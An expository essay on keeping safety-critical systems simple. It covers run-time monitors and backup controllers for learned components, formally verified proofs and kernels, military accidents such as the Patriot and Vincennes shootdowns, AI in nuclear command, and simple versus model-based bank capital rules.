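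In a system with many changing quantities, engineers can find a recovery region with a Lyapunov function, an energy-like quantity that the backup controller always reduces. A ball released in a bowl loses energy to friction, so it never climbs higher than its starting point. Similarly, if the Lyapunov function starts below some level, it stays below that level while the backup is in control. Engineers look for the highest level that keeps the system within its safety limits, and set the monitor to switch to the backup at that level.

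The calculation is easier for a car that must always be able to stop before an obstacle. Suppose its brakes slow it by 5 metres per second every second and take half a second to act. At speed v, in metres per second, it needs

stopping distance = 0.5v + v²/10

The car's stopping distance is 15 metres at 10 m/s, 50 metres at 20 m/s and 105 metres at 30 m/s. Suppose the car is travelling at 20 m/s, 53 metres from an obstacle, and the monitor checks a command every tenth of a second. If the network outputs a command to hold the speed, the car will be 51 metres away at the next check and will need 50 to stop, so the monitor allows it. If the network outputs a command to accelerate by 3 m/s², the car will be just under 51 metres away but will need 51.4 to stop, so the monitor rejects the command and the backup brakes. The calculation uses only speed, distance and braking power, so an inspector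 can check it without knowing anything about the network.

The Boeing 777 has a similar arrangement. Its normal flight controller is a sophisticated program written for that aircraft, while its secondary controller uses control laws from the 747 that had been in service for over 25 years. These laws make a good backup because people have tested and used them for so long that engineers have little left to check. Sha calls the secondary controller simple for this reason, which is a different meaning of "simple" from having few dependencies.

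But even software that has seen much use can fail in new conditions. The first Ariane 5 rocket was lost in 1996 because guidance software that had worked on Ariane 4 could not handle the new rocket's higher horizontal speed.

### Flight tests and aviation standards

US Air Force F-16 fighters carry an automatic system that prevents them from flying into the ground. ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021) uses this kind of system as an example of *run-time assurance*, the general name for safeguards like Simplex that act while a system is operating. When a crash is imminent, the system takes over from the pilot, steers the aircraft away from the ground and returns control. The pilot, who may be disoriented or unconscious, is the unverified component. The Air Force credits the system with saving more than ten pilots.

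Learned controllers have less of a track record. In September 2023, they flew the X-62A, a modified F-16, in practice dogfights against a crewed F-16 as part of a programme run by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. Safety pilots on board could take over, but DARPA reported that they did not have to during the dogfights, so those flights did not test a takeover. In *Run-Time Assurance for Learning-Enabled Systems*, Cofer and colleagues (2020) demonstrated a safeguard for a neural network that steers a taxiing aircraft, and reported that the safeguard maintained safety despite defects in the network.

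The ASTM standard was written mainly for drones. It allows an aircraft to use a component that has not gone through normal aviation checks, as long as verified parts monitor it and can take over. Designers must work out where this protection applies:

coverage = (states where a monitor can detect trouble) ∩ (states where a backup can recover)

Suppose a drone's monitor works at any height up to 120 metres, and its only backup is a parachute that needs 30 metres to open. The safeguard then covers heights from 30 to 120 metres, and the designers have to find another way to make take-off and landing safe.

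ASTM also requires designers to account for every delay between the first sensor reading and the end of the recovery. It recommends setting an acceptable rate of false alarms and warns against using the safeguard to make up for a badly designed component. In return, manufacturers can update the complex component after certification with fewer changes to the approval. This is a considerable advantage for learned components, which developers often retrain.

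The standard, which ASTM lists as active, covers how to contain an unverified component but not how to develop a learned one. *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation by the standards bodies SAE International and EUROCAE, gave June 2026 as the target for publishing a joint standard on developing learned components. In November 2026, *GURU* still described the joint standard as in development. EUROCAE's *WG-114* lists a separate analysis of the joint standard's gaps for reinforcement learning (training by trial and error), with a target date of June 2027. Developers often train controllers this way, so the first edition may not fully cover some of the components that most need a safeguard.

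### What the safeguard depends on

According to Sha, engineers have to verify that faults in the complex software cannot corrupt the backup, that the backup runs in time, and that it works despite every fault they have allowed for. Nuclear regulators apply the first requirement to whole systems. Canada, for example, requires complete separation between a reactor's safety systems and its control systems, according to *Separating Safety and Control Systems to Reduce Complexity*.

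The monitor also needs accurate information. Suppose the road is wet and the car's brakes are half as effective as the monitor's formula assumes. At 20 m/s the car now needs 90 metres to stop. The backup still starts braking at 50 metres, and the car hits the obstacle at about 14 m/s (50 km/h). The designers could assume a wet road at all times, but the backup would then interrupt normal driving on dry roads when the car is in no danger.

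Even a low rate of false alarms can cause frequent unnecessary interventions. A monitor that checks ten times a second makes 36,000 checks an hour. If one check in a million gives a false alarm, the backup takes over without cause about once every 28 hours of driving. For someone who drives two hours a day, that is an unexpected emergency stop every fortnight, and the car behind may not stop in time. Switching back and forth near the edge of the recovery region can also make a vehicle behave erratically, so designers have to prevent it.

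A better estimate of the recovery region reduces unnecessary interventions, but it can be hard to get. Foo notes that engineers often lack a precise model of a chemical plant and may have to find the region by experiment. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) describes designs that use several layers of backup to make the system less cautious. Each layer gives engineers more to verify, so the core becomes less simple. There is also no general-purpose switching rule, so engineers have to design one for each use (*The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*, 2025).

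Finally, the backup needs a safe state to reach. A car can usually stop, but an aircraft has to keep flying until it can land. Even a car is not safe if it stops on a railway crossing. During the San Francisco blackout, Waymo's cars made congestion worse while they waited for confirmation.

### Synergistic Simplex

Driverless cars present a special difficulty because the safeguard has to detect obstacles, and the best detectors use machine learning. In *Synergistic Simplex*, Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues, including Sha, (2026) try to get some of the benefit of learned perception without having to trust it completely.

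They build on an earlier design called Perception Simplex. Its safety layer uses lidar, which measures distances with laser pulses, and a geometric method with no learned parts. The method is certain to detect an obstacle at distance x if the obstacle's height is at least kx + b, where k and b depend on the sensor and the settings. Suppose k is 0.01 and b is 0.2 metres. The method then detects anything at least 0.7 metres high from 50 metres away, so the car in the earlier example can travel at 20 m/s and still stop in time. It is certain to detect an object 0.35 metres high only within 15 metres, which limits the car to 10 m/s if it must stop for objects that small.

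Perception Simplex can respond to danger only by stopping, and it has no information about where the lanes are. It may therefore brake hard for a vehicle parked in the next lane. *Synergistic Simplex* adds two connections between the safety layer and the learned software.

- **From the safety layer to the learned software.** When the safety layer finds a proposed action unsafe, it tells the planner about the obstacle and asks for a new plan. If the new plan passes the check, the car follows it. If not, the car brakes.
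- **From the learned software to the safety layer.** The safety layer uses the learned lane detector to judge how much an obstacle matters. The car brakes for obstacles in its own lane, eases off the throttle for those in the next lane, and ignores those further away.

Safety standards normally forbid the second connection, because a mistake in the learned software could spread to its safeguard. Bansal and colleagues prove that the original guarantee still holds if neither the lane detector nor the obstacle detector depends on the other's output. If the obstacle detector fails but the lane detector is right, the safety layer still prevents a collision. They don't allow the safety layer to use any learned component that feeds the obstacle detector, since one fault there could disable both the detector and the safety layer.

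They tested the design in simulation by making the learned software miss a stationary obstacle, with ten runs for each system and obstacle position.

| System | Collisions, obstacle in the car's lane | Routes completed, obstacle in the next lane |
|---|---|---|
| Learned software alone | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Perception Simplex | 0 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| With the lane detector added | 0 of 10 | 7 of 10 |

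No system hit the obstacle in the next lane. With the lane detector, the car completed the route in about 15 seconds, compared with 10.5 seconds for the learned software alone. The driving software in this simulator could not accept new constraints, so the researchers tested the other connection in a different simulator. There the car avoided an obstacle in its own lane and completed its route in 29 of 39 runs. Nobody has yet tested both connections in one vehicle.

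The results show that a safeguard can become much less disruptive without losing its guarantee, but the guarantee is narrow. It assumes that the sensors work, the lane detector is correct, and obstacles are either stationary or moving away from the car, so it does not cover a pedestrian stepping into the road.

The assumption about lanes is the most questionable. In the test, one neural network detected both lanes and obstacles from the same camera and lidar data. Neither output depended on the other, but glare or an unfamiliar road could make both wrong at once. If the network missed a stationary car ahead and also misjudged the lanes, so that the car appeared to be in the next one, the new design would only ease off the throttle, while Perception Simplex would brake. Bansal and colleagues acknowledge that their design is riskier than Perception Simplex when both lane and obstacle detection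 fail. They call the increase marginal, but its size depends on how often the two fail together, which they did not measure.

### Proofs that few people understand

Mathematicians can separate a complex author from a simple checker even more completely. A program called a proof assistant requires the author to write out a proof in small steps. A small core program checks that each step follows from earlier results by a fixed rule, and it can take the steps one at a time, as in Turing's long addition. The check doesn't depend on how the author found the proof, and an incorrect proof fails it.

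In October 2026, OpenAI released an AI-written proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, with a version for the proof assistant Lean. The result implies that, for many optimisation problems, no known fast method can guarantee even slightly better answers than the standard approximations. Scott Aaronson's *The Mathocalypse* (2026) reports that Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, said the proof introduced a completely new construction. Lean could confirm that each step was valid when at most a few people understood the construction.

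Engineers can use the same method on software. seL4 is a kernel, the part of an operating system that controls access to memory and hardware. *seL4: Formal Verification of an OS Kernel* (Klein et al., 2009) reports a proof that the kernel's 8,700 lines of C code meet their specification. Testing and early use had found 16 defects in the code, and work on the proof found another 144. The proof was about 200,000 lines long and took about 20 person-years, including work on tools. A proof assistant has checked the proof, so an assessor does not have to read it.

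This weakens premise 2, since people can vouch for a program that has been proved correct even if they have not followed the proof. But they still need to understand the program to repair or extend it. Simplicity also helped the seL4 team, because their proof has about 23 lines for every line of code. At that rate, a kernel of 30 million lines, roughly the size of Linux, would need nearly 700 million lines of proof. AI may make proofs of that length practical, which would remove one of the reasons to keep code small.

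A correct proof can prove the wrong statement. If a specification for a sorting program requires only that the output be in order, a program that always returns an empty list meets it. Sha's sorting example avoids this problem because the verified routine cannot delete items. Mathematical statements can have similar problems. In Lean, 2 - 3 equals 0 for natural numbers, so a theorem that involves subtraction may not mean what its author intended. Someone who relies on the proof of the Unique Games Conjecture can skip reading the proof, but has to check that the formal statement and its definitions express the conjecture.

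The seL4 proof depends on a model of the hardware and does not cover information that leaks through the timing of operations. In 2018, researchers published the Spectre and Meltdown attacks, which use timing to read secret data from many ordinary processors. A customer who thought "proved secure" covered every kind of leak would have been mistaken, although the attacks did not reveal an error in the proof.

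People therefore have to understand the specification even if they don't read the code or the proof. The rule that a car must always be able to stop before an obstacle is short enough for engineers and officials to discuss. There is no such rule for much of what learned components do. Nobody has written an exact definition of what a pedestrian looks like to a camera, so nobody can prove that a network recognises every pedestrian. Perception Simplex avoids the problem by guaranteeing only that the car will detect any object above a certain height, whatever it is.

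## Military systems

Enemies study a military system's sensors and adapt, unlike the obstacles that a car's safeguards are built to handle. They look for conditions that the designers never tested, and a complex system has more of these. But a simple system may be too slow to counter an enemy, or unable to handle all the ways an enemy can attack.

### Danzig's warning

Richard Danzig, a former US Secretary of the Navy, wrote *Technology Roulette* (2018) for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. He argued that military superiority is not the same as security, and predicted that "complex, opaque, novel, and interactive technologies" would bring accidents, sabotage and emergent effects, meaning behaviour that nobody designed but that arises when parts interact.

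Armed forces often justify new technology by saying that it deters attacks. Danzig replies that deterrence does not prevent mistakes. Rivals also tend to copy new technology quickly, and they may spend less on safety. He therefore expects the pursuit of superiority to increase the risk of losing control. He concedes that nobody can estimate this risk reliably, which makes it hard to weigh against the risk of falling behind.

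Danzig thinks keeping a "human in the loop" is of little and declining benefit. Breaking Defense's *Why A 'Human In The Loop' Can't Control AI*, based on an interview with him, explains that pilots and missile crews now see the enemy mostly on screens, so the computer that recommends an action also supplies the evidence for it. Suppose software misidentifies one target in 100. A person who has a separate source of information and catches nine mistakes in ten reduces the error rate to 1 in 1,000. A person who sees only the software's display and catches one in ten reduces it only to 9 in 1,000.

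*Technology Roulette* makes three main recommendations:

1. Plan for accidents, emergent effects and sabotage, and shift some of the effort that goes into preparing for hostile acts towards inadvertent ones.
2. Design systems to limit the consequences of failure and to make recovery easier, as well as to be effective and efficient.
3. Work with opponents to reduce the risk of accidents on both sides, through agreed reporting systems, shared controls, common contingency plans, norms and treaties.

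In the interview, Danzig also suggested built-in off switches and more use of red teams, groups that look for weaknesses from an outsider's point of view.

Danzig's 2014 report on computer security, *Surviving on a Diet of Poisoned Fruit*, advised removing inessential functions from critical systems. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Report Warns of Inherent Risks in Cyber Technology*, it also proposed talks with Russia and China about the insecurity of the computers used for nuclear command and attack warning.

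By July 2025, Danzig was stressing the danger of delay. In ChinaTalk's *Richard Danzig on AI and Cyber*, he said that the Department of Defense knew about AI but needed "to get out of bed". AI can help attackers or defenders find software flaws, so whoever uses it first gains a large but temporary advantage. This is compatible with his earlier view, since a defender who repairs flaws early is harder to sabotage. But a military that adopts a technology faster has less time to design for failure and recovery.

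### The Patriot shootdowns

The US Army's Patriot system shoots down aircraft and missiles. It fires only if an operator authorises it in semi-automatic mode, but in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it. John Hawley, an Army psychologist who worked on the Patriot for more than 35 years, explains in *Patriot Wars* (2017) that the automatic mode came from Safeguard, a system for intercepting nuclear missiles at the edge of space. The Patriot works lower down, where it is much easier to mistake one object for another. The Army at first told crews not to use the automatic mode, but began using it against Iraqi ballistic missiles in 1991 because people could not react fast enough.

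During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, a Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) gives the following account.

1. The Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait. Its identification friend or foe (IFF) equipment, which answers coded radio queries, had a fault that the crew did not know about.
2. The Patriot's software classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, a type that homes in on radars. The criteria covered such missiles from all over the world, so they were broad enough to fit a descending jet.
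3. The battery queried the aircraft in an encrypted IFF mode and got no reply. It had not loaded the codes for a second, unencrypted mode.
4. The Patriot crew had about a minute to decide. Their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so they could reach headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery. They fired, killing both men in the Tornado.

The crew followed their rules and their training, which taught them to react quickly and trust the system. The inquiry concluded that if the crew had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its path changed. The inquiry also judged that the crew would have been more likely to recognise a friendly aircraft if they had known more about the surrounding airspace, which supports Danzig's point about independent information.

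Commanders then put the launchers on standby so that someone could take a second look before firing. But they left the automatic mode on, which changed what an order to ready the launchers would do.

| | Launchers on standby | Launchers ready |
|---|---|---|
| Semi-automatic mode | No launch | Launch only if an operator authorises it |
| Automatic mode | No launch | Launch unless an operator stops it |

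About ten days after the first shootdown, radar interference created a false ballistic missile on a Patriot display. An officer at battalion headquarters ordered the launchers to ready, meaning only to prepare. According to Hawley, the officer either did not know that the batteries were in automatic mode or forgot what the order would do. A Patriot missile launched, found no ballistic missile and homed in on a US Navy F/A-18 instead, killing the pilot. (Breaking Defense reports that the Army had switched off the automatic mode and the order switched it back on. Hawley led the Army's study of its operators after the shootdowns, so his version is probably more reliable.)

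The Defense Science Board (2005), a Pentagon advisory committee, still judged the Patriot's missile defence a substantial success. Batteries engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they defended, and none caused damage or deaths. But coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, more than 4,000 for every enemy missile. Mistaking one sortie in 20,000 for a missile would produce about two wrong engagements alongside the nine correct ones, an error rate of 18%. *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007) reports the same rate for US units. If Iraq had fired 900 missiles, two mistakes would have been 0.2% of engagements. The automatic mode therefore suited a heavy attack much better than the war the Army was fighting.

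After the second shootdown, the Air Force barred Patriot units from firing without its permission, even in self-defence. The Army later revised the software, added oversight of firing decisions and taught crews to question the system's classifications. But in 2017 Hawley wrote that the Army had not lengthened training substantially, and that similar mistakes still happened in tests when events did not follow the script.

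### The Vincennes

On 3 July 1988, the crew of the US cruiser Vincennes mistook Iran Air Flight 655 for an Iranian F-14 fighter and shot it down over the Strait of Hormuz, killing all 290 people on board. The ship's Aegis combat system had collected accurate data, but the crew misread it, and the first official account repeated several of their errors. The Los Angeles Times article *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate* compares that account with the Navy inquiry's findings.

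| | First official account | Inquiry |
|---|---|---|
| Altitude | 7,000–9,000 feet, diving | 10,000 feet, climbing |
| Speed | Over 500 mph | 400–475 mph |
| Route | Outside the normal air corridor | Inside the corridor |

Jeffrey Ding's *Machine Failing* (2024) describes three possible reasons for the mistake about altitude. First, the display did not show whether an aircraft was climbing or descending, so operators in combat had to compare readings taken at different times. Second, they may have mistaken the airliner's decreasing distance from the ship for its altitude. Third, Aegis may have changed the airliner's track number from 4474 to 4131 to match another ship's label, then given 4474 to a US Navy aircraft landing on a distant carrier. Anyone who then asked about 4474 would have received data on the Navy aircraft, which was descending.

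The crew decided to fire only four minutes after the airliner appeared on radar, so they had little chance to discover such a mix-up. The Los Angeles Times article *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors* reported that after the inquiry, the Defense Secretary announced changes to the displays and psychological testing for Aegis operators. No one on the ship was disciplined.

The automatic renumbering, if it happened, was the kind of hidden dependency that simplicity is meant to remove. But adding a climb-or-descend indicator would have made the system easier to understand, though less simple. For operators in a hurry, comprehensibility may matter more than simplicity.

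### Ding's rival explanation

Ding argues that such accidents begin years earlier, when the military buys its software. The Pentagon has usually followed a "waterfall" process, in which officials specify requirements, contractors design and build the software, and operators try it only near the end. Ding calls his account *software development lifecycle theory*. It says that hearing from operators too late causes accidents in three ways:

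- The controls and displays are confusing.
- Developers miss hazards because they don't know how operators will use the system.
- Operators discover other hazards in testing, when fixing them has become too expensive.

A clock error in the Patriot missile defence system contributed to the deaths of 28 American soldiers in Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, in 1991. The clock counted tenths of a second, but a tenth cannot be written exactly in binary, so each count was wrong by about 0.000000095 seconds. After 100 hours of continuous running, the error had grown to 0.34 seconds, in which time a Scud missile travels more than 500 metres. The battery searched for the incoming Scud in the wrong place and did not fire. Specialists knew of the problem and had written a correction, but they did not treat it as urgent because they doubted that anyone would run the system for so long without restarting it.

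The Vincennes case also fits the theory. Matt Jaffe, an engineer at the contractor RCA who had served on warships in Vietnam, argued unsuccessfully in the 1970s for an indicator showing changes in altitude. He told Ding that the Navy reviewed the written specification and then returned for one meeting of a few hours. The Tornado case fits too, since tests had already shown that the Patriot could mistake aircraft for anti-radiation missiles. Ding makes a similar argument about the collision of the John S. McCain.

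Ding contrasts this with the evacuation of Kabul in August 2021. The United States and its allies flew out more than 120,000 people, and the US Air Force scheduled the flights with software from Kessel Run, its own development unit. Kessel Run builds software in short cycles and gets feedback from users throughout. The evacuation required far more flights than the planning tool could handle, and the tool began to have trouble loading. Within 12 hours, the developers had made several repairs while liaison officers told them what the users needed.

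This is good evidence that developers who know their software and its users can repair it quickly, but weaker evidence about accidents. Ding acknowledges that it was one mission, and that a failure might have left an aircraft without refuelling support, which is less serious than shooting down an airliner. Ding also compares three accidents with one success, so the article can't show how often each way of buying software leads to accidents. Leveson (2019), in *An Engineering Perspective on Avoiding Inadvertent Nuclear War*, gives the counterexample of the space shuttle's control software, which had extraordinarily few errors in flight. She credits careful analysis of requirements before design, and calls arguments for building first and specifying later "nonsensical".

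Procurement and complexity probably explain different parts of these accidents. Ding's theory accounts well for the Dhahran clock error and the Tornado, where people knew of the fault and left it in place. It accounts less well for the F/A-18, where a false radar track combined with a precaution that was only days old. Ding accepts that this case fits Perrow's theory of normal accidents better than the others do. He also argues that poor procurement can leave a military with complex, tightly coupled systems. If so, listening to operators earlier would be one way to make systems simpler.

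### Nuclear command and control

The best military evidence for simplicity comes from nuclear weapons. Leveson notes that false alarms over the past 50 years never led to a launch, and attributes this mostly to conservative engineering. To prevent accidental detonation, designers rely on simple mechanical devices and three principles:

- **Isolation.** Barriers keep electrical energy away from the detonators.
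- **Incompatibility.** The weapon arms only after receiving a signal that an accident is very unlikely to produce. If the signal is a sequence of 24 pulses, each long or short, a random sequence has a 1 in 16.8 million chance of matching it.
- **Inoperability.** In a fire or crash, an essential part stops working before the barriers fail.

An inspector can check each of the three principles separately. Leveson's examples include the bomber crashes at Palomares in Spain (1966) and Thule in Greenland (1968), where the bombs' conventional explosives went off and scattered plutonium without causing a nuclear explosion. But weapons designers adopted the three principles together only in the 1970s, so the crashes are evidence for earlier precautions, and perhaps for luck.

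Old equipment can also be safe because it is not connected to outside networks. In 2016, the US Government Accountability Office reported that a system for sending orders to nuclear forces ran on a 1970s IBM computer and eight-inch floppy disks. An attacker could not reach it over the internet, but spare parts had become hard to find, and an isolated machine is harder to update. Isolation does not require obsolete parts, however, and in 2019 the Air Force replaced the disks with modern storage while keeping the system off the internet.

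Old systems can be complex too. In 1979, US warning computers showed a large Soviet attack after training data got into the live system. Ding says this coincided, improbably, with a brief circuit failure. Officers checked the satellites and radars directly and found no missiles. Unlike the Tornado's attackers, they had a source of information other than the computer's conclusion.

The United States began planning a complete overhaul of its nuclear command system in 2018. The Arms Control Association's *'Skynet' Revisited* warns that people may keep the final decision to launch while AI assesses the enemy's intentions and narrows the possible responses. Supporters of AI can answer that faster analysis would give a president more time to think, since a submarine-launched missile may arrive within 15 minutes. But the extra time helps only if the analysis is right, and every alarm so far has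 been false, so there are no real nuclear attacks to learn from.

Leveson would ban AI from nuclear command because nobody can provide adequate assurance for it, and would use software only where more dependable hardware can't do the job. Official commitments are narrower. In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that people should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, but this does not stop either country from using AI to interpret warnings. The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), an American non-profit, recommends in *Assessing and Managing the Benefits and Risks of Artificial Intelligence* that nuclear states declare what role people will have, what limits they will set on AI, or both. NTI (2025) later raised the concern that a human in the loop may be necessary but not sufficient.

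Ding and Leveson come closest to agreeing about nuclear command, where Ding accepts that rapid development without a full specification may not be suitable. Developers can improve a flight-planning tool after it fails, but they would not get that chance with a launch system after a mistaken launch.

### American rules and the war with Iran

Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's main policy on autonomous weapons, was revised in 2023. It requires designs that allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" and controls that trained operators can readily understand, but it does not require systems to be simple. Nor does it always require a human in the loop. Senior officials must review many autonomous weapons before development and again before use, though some are exempt, including some supervised systems that defend against sudden or overwhelming attacks.

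Such rules can be hard to enforce. Hawley reports that air defence units had worked for about 20 years under a similar requirement for "positive human control", which nobody had clearly defined. In practice, it could mean little more than having someone at the console.

The Pentagon has also put more weight on speed. Its January 2026 AI strategy said that the risks of moving too slowly outweigh those of imperfect alignment (AI that does not quite do what people intend). It set a goal of making the newest models available within 30 days of their public release. The Pentagon has also resisted suppliers' limits. Anthropic asked for assurances that the military would not use its model Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions and declared the company a supply-chain risk. A federal appeals court upheld that designation in September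 2026 (The Next Web, *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*, October 2026).

The war that the United States and Israel began against Iran on 28 February 2026 showed how fast targeting had become. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (Newsweek, November 2026) reports that Maven, an AI-enabled targeting system made by Palantir, helped the US military strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. One strike hit a school in Minab and killed about 120 children.

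The software's part in that strike is disputed. Press reports citing US officials blame outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (September 2026). Maven reportedly ran Claude at the time. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that a person makes the final decision and that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had played, according to The Next Web. As of late November, the Pentagon had not released its findings.

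The strike does not show that a simpler system would have spared the school, because an out-of-date target list could mislead someone using a paper map just as easily. But speed affects how likely people are to notice an old entry. A thousand targets in 24 hours is one every 86 seconds. If 50 teams shared the work, though, each would have had 72 minutes per target, and staff may have checked many targets before the war. An investigator would need to know how many people reviewed the Minab target, how long they had, and whether they saw more recent information than Maven contained.

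### When the enemy is faster

The main military objection to simplicity is that attacks can come faster than people can make decisions. If a crew needs a minute for each decision and 20 missiles arrive within five minutes, it can deal with about five of them. Hawley, who has criticised the Patriot's automation for decades, accepts that defending against a large missile attack requires it. By Ashby's law, a force also needs enough different responses to meet an enemy's different kinds of attack. Complex forces have also won decisively, as in 1991, when a coalition with stealth aircraft, satellites and guided weapons defeated Iraq's large army in six weeks.

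However, an enemy can also make complexity less useful. In 1985, the computer scientist David Parnas resigned from a panel advising on the Strategic Defense Initiative, President Reagan's plan for a shield against Soviet missiles. *War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus* recounts his reasons. The software would depend on assumptions about enemy weapons and decoys, and the enemy could change either on the day of battle. Nobody could test the software realistically beforehand. Military software usually became reliable because programmers repaired it in the field, but a nuclear war lasting 30 to 90 minutes would leave no time for that. AI may now make repairs much faster, but developers would still have to find out what the enemy had changed.

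Simple methods have sometimes worked well against complex forces. In Millennium Challenge, a 2002 US war game, the retired Marine general Paul Van Riper played the enemy. He sent orders by motorcycle courier so that the other side could not intercept them, then used missiles and small boats to sink much of a simulated American fleet. The organisers refloated the ships and restricted what he could do. Critics said the simulation had made his attack unrealistically effective, but the advantage of using couriers did not depend on how realistic the attack was.

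In the war in Ukraine, both sides jam the radio links of each other's drones, and both have responded by flying drones on a long fibre-optic cable, which radio jamming cannot affect. The cable limits the drone's range and can snag. Ukraine also listens for attack drones with thousands of microphones on poles. General James Hecker, who then commanded US air forces in Europe, said in 2024 that each sensor cost about $400 to $500, and that gun crews using the network had shot down 80 of 84 drones in one attack. The network does not depend on any one microphone, though as a whole it is not especially simple.

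Being easy to replace can matter as much as being easy to understand. Jordan Schneider, who interviewed Danzig for ChinaTalk, gives the example of Japan before the Second World War, which selected very few pilots and gave them fast, agile fighters that could not take much damage. This worked well at first, but in a long war Japan would have done better with more pilots who were merely good and sturdier aircraft that were easier to build.

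These examples support keeping many military systems simple, but some still need to be complex. Microphones can't stop ballistic missiles, and Ukraine has relied on Patriots for that. The figures from 2003 suggest using the automatic mode only during heavy missile attacks, when few of the objects on the screen are friendly. Someone still has to recognise that such an attack has begun, and an enemy who knows the rule can send decoys to trigger the automatic mode while friendly aircraft are in the air.

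## Banks and financial markets

Bankers study capital rules and shift their business towards whatever the rules treat too leniently. Regulators have often responded by making the rules more detailed. Some economists think the added detail has made banks less safe, and researchers have tested this by comparing simple and complex rules on the same banks and loans.

### How capital rules work

A bank lends money that it has mostly borrowed from depositors and other lenders. The rest comes from its shareholders and is called capital. A bank with £100 of loans, £95 of debts and £5 of capital can lose £5 on its loans and still repay everyone it owes. If it loses £6, it is insolvent. Regulators therefore set a minimum amount of capital, and they have three main ways of calculating it.

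The first Basel Accord, an international agreement reached in 1988, used fixed risk weights:

minimum capital = 8% × sum of (each asset × its risk weight)

Loans to companies had a weight of 100% and mortgages a weight of 50%, so £100 of company loans required £8 of capital and £100 of mortgages required £4. The weights did not depend on how likely a particular borrower was to repay.

Basel II, published in 2004, let banks use their own models instead. A bank sorts its borrowers into grades and estimates the chance that a borrower in each grade will default within a year. A formula turns that estimate into a capital requirement, set so that losses should exceed it only once in 1,000 years. The table gives the formula's results for a typical company loan, assuming the loan has two and a half years to run and the bank loses 45% of it in a default.

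| Estimated chance of default within a year | Capital for a £100 loan, Basel II formula | Capital for a £100 loan, Basel I |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | £2.37 | £8 |
| 1% | £7.39 | £8 |
| 5% | £11.99 | £8 |

The formula requires more capital for loans to riskier companies, but the amount depends heavily on the bank's estimate of how likely they are to default. If defaults are rare for a few years and the bank lowers its estimate from 1% to 0.1%, the requirement falls by two-thirds, even if the borrowers are no safer.

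The third method, the leverage ratio, divides capital by total assets without adjusting for risk. Basel III, agreed in 2010, introduced a minimum of 3%.

### The dog and the frisbee

The best-known attack on complex bank rules is *The dog and the frisbee* (Haldane and Madouros, 2012), a speech that Andrew Haldane, then the Bank of England's director for financial stability, gave to central bankers in Jackson Hole, Wyoming. Haldane and Madouros point out that a dog can catch a frisbee without knowing any physics. It runs at a speed that keeps its angle of gaze to the frisbee roughly constant. They argue that regulators facing an uncertain financial system also need simple rules.

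The Basel rules on bank capital grew from 30 pages in Basel I to 347 in Basel II and 616 in Basel III. A large bank once needed fewer than ten calculations to find its capital requirement, and by 2012 it needed several million. Yet banks typically estimated their credit models from 20 to 30 years of data, which is barely one cycle of boom and crisis. With so many quantities to estimate from so little data, the models had high variance, as optimised investment portfolios do.

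Haldane and Madouros tested how well capital ratios before the 2008 crisis predicted which banks would fail. Their first sample had about 100 banks with more than $100 billion in assets, of which 37 failed or needed government intervention. The failed banks had significantly lower leverage ratios than the survivors, by 1.2 percentage points on average, but their risk-weighted ratios did not differ significantly.

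A second sample, of about 8,500 mostly small American banks, gave the opposite result, with the risk-weighted ratio predicting failure and the leverage ratio not reliably doing so. One possible reason is that small banks have simpler assets, whose risks are easier to measure. Another is that American banks already had to meet a leverage requirement, which may have encouraged them to hold riskier assets.

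Even among the American banks, a model with more indicators did badly when it had little data. Haldane and Madouros combined five standard measures of a bank's health and fitted the model to 100 banks at a time. It predicted failures among other banks less accurately than assigning every bank the same average risk. When fitted to 1,000 banks, it was more accurate than the average but less accurate than a single measure of liquidity (how much cash and other easily sold assets a bank holds).

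Haldane and Madouros proposed removing banks' own models from the capital rules and giving the leverage ratio at least equal standing. They also wanted fewer but more experienced supervisors, a charge on complexity, and a simpler industry structure, perhaps with limits on bank size. Readers tended to focus on the proposal they liked. Rehm, in *U.K.'s Haldane*, reports that the Wall Street Journal read the speech as an argument against hiring more examiners, while an economics blog read it as an argument for breaking up big banks.

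### Testing the rules on simulated loans

The fullest test of the argument is the study by Aikman and colleagues, several of whom worked at the Bank of England. They took default rates on company bonds from 1920 to 2011, cut them into overlapping ten-year blocks and joined random blocks to make 100 artificial histories, each 100,000 periods long. They then applied three capital rules to a loan portfolio like those of the largest British banks. The rules were Basel I; the "standardised" version of Basel II, which sets fixed weights according to ratings from outside agencies; and the model-based rule, with default rates estimated from the previous five years.

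| Loans | Losses exceeded capital: model-based rule | Basel I | Standardised Basel II |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole portfolio | 1.0% of the time | Never | Never |
| B-rated (risky) | 1.9% | 1.2% | Never |
| CCC to C (riskiest) | 6.4% | 30% | 18.7% |

The model-based rule was meant to fail 0.1% of the time but failed ten times as often. It also required only about two-thirds as much capital as the simpler rules. To test whether this explained the result, Aikman and colleagues rescaled the standardised weights so that both rules required the same capital on average, and these fixed weights still did better.

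The main problem was timing. After five calm years, the last crisis dropped out of the data, and the rule let banks reduce their capital when they might soon need it. After a crisis, it made them hold more than they needed. Extending the history to about 20 years brought the failure rate down to the intended 0.1%, but a long history makes a model slow to adjust to a lasting change in the economy.

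Models did better on the riskiest loans because defaults were common enough to keep the estimates high. But the model-based rule required two to three times as much capital for these loans as the fixed weights did.

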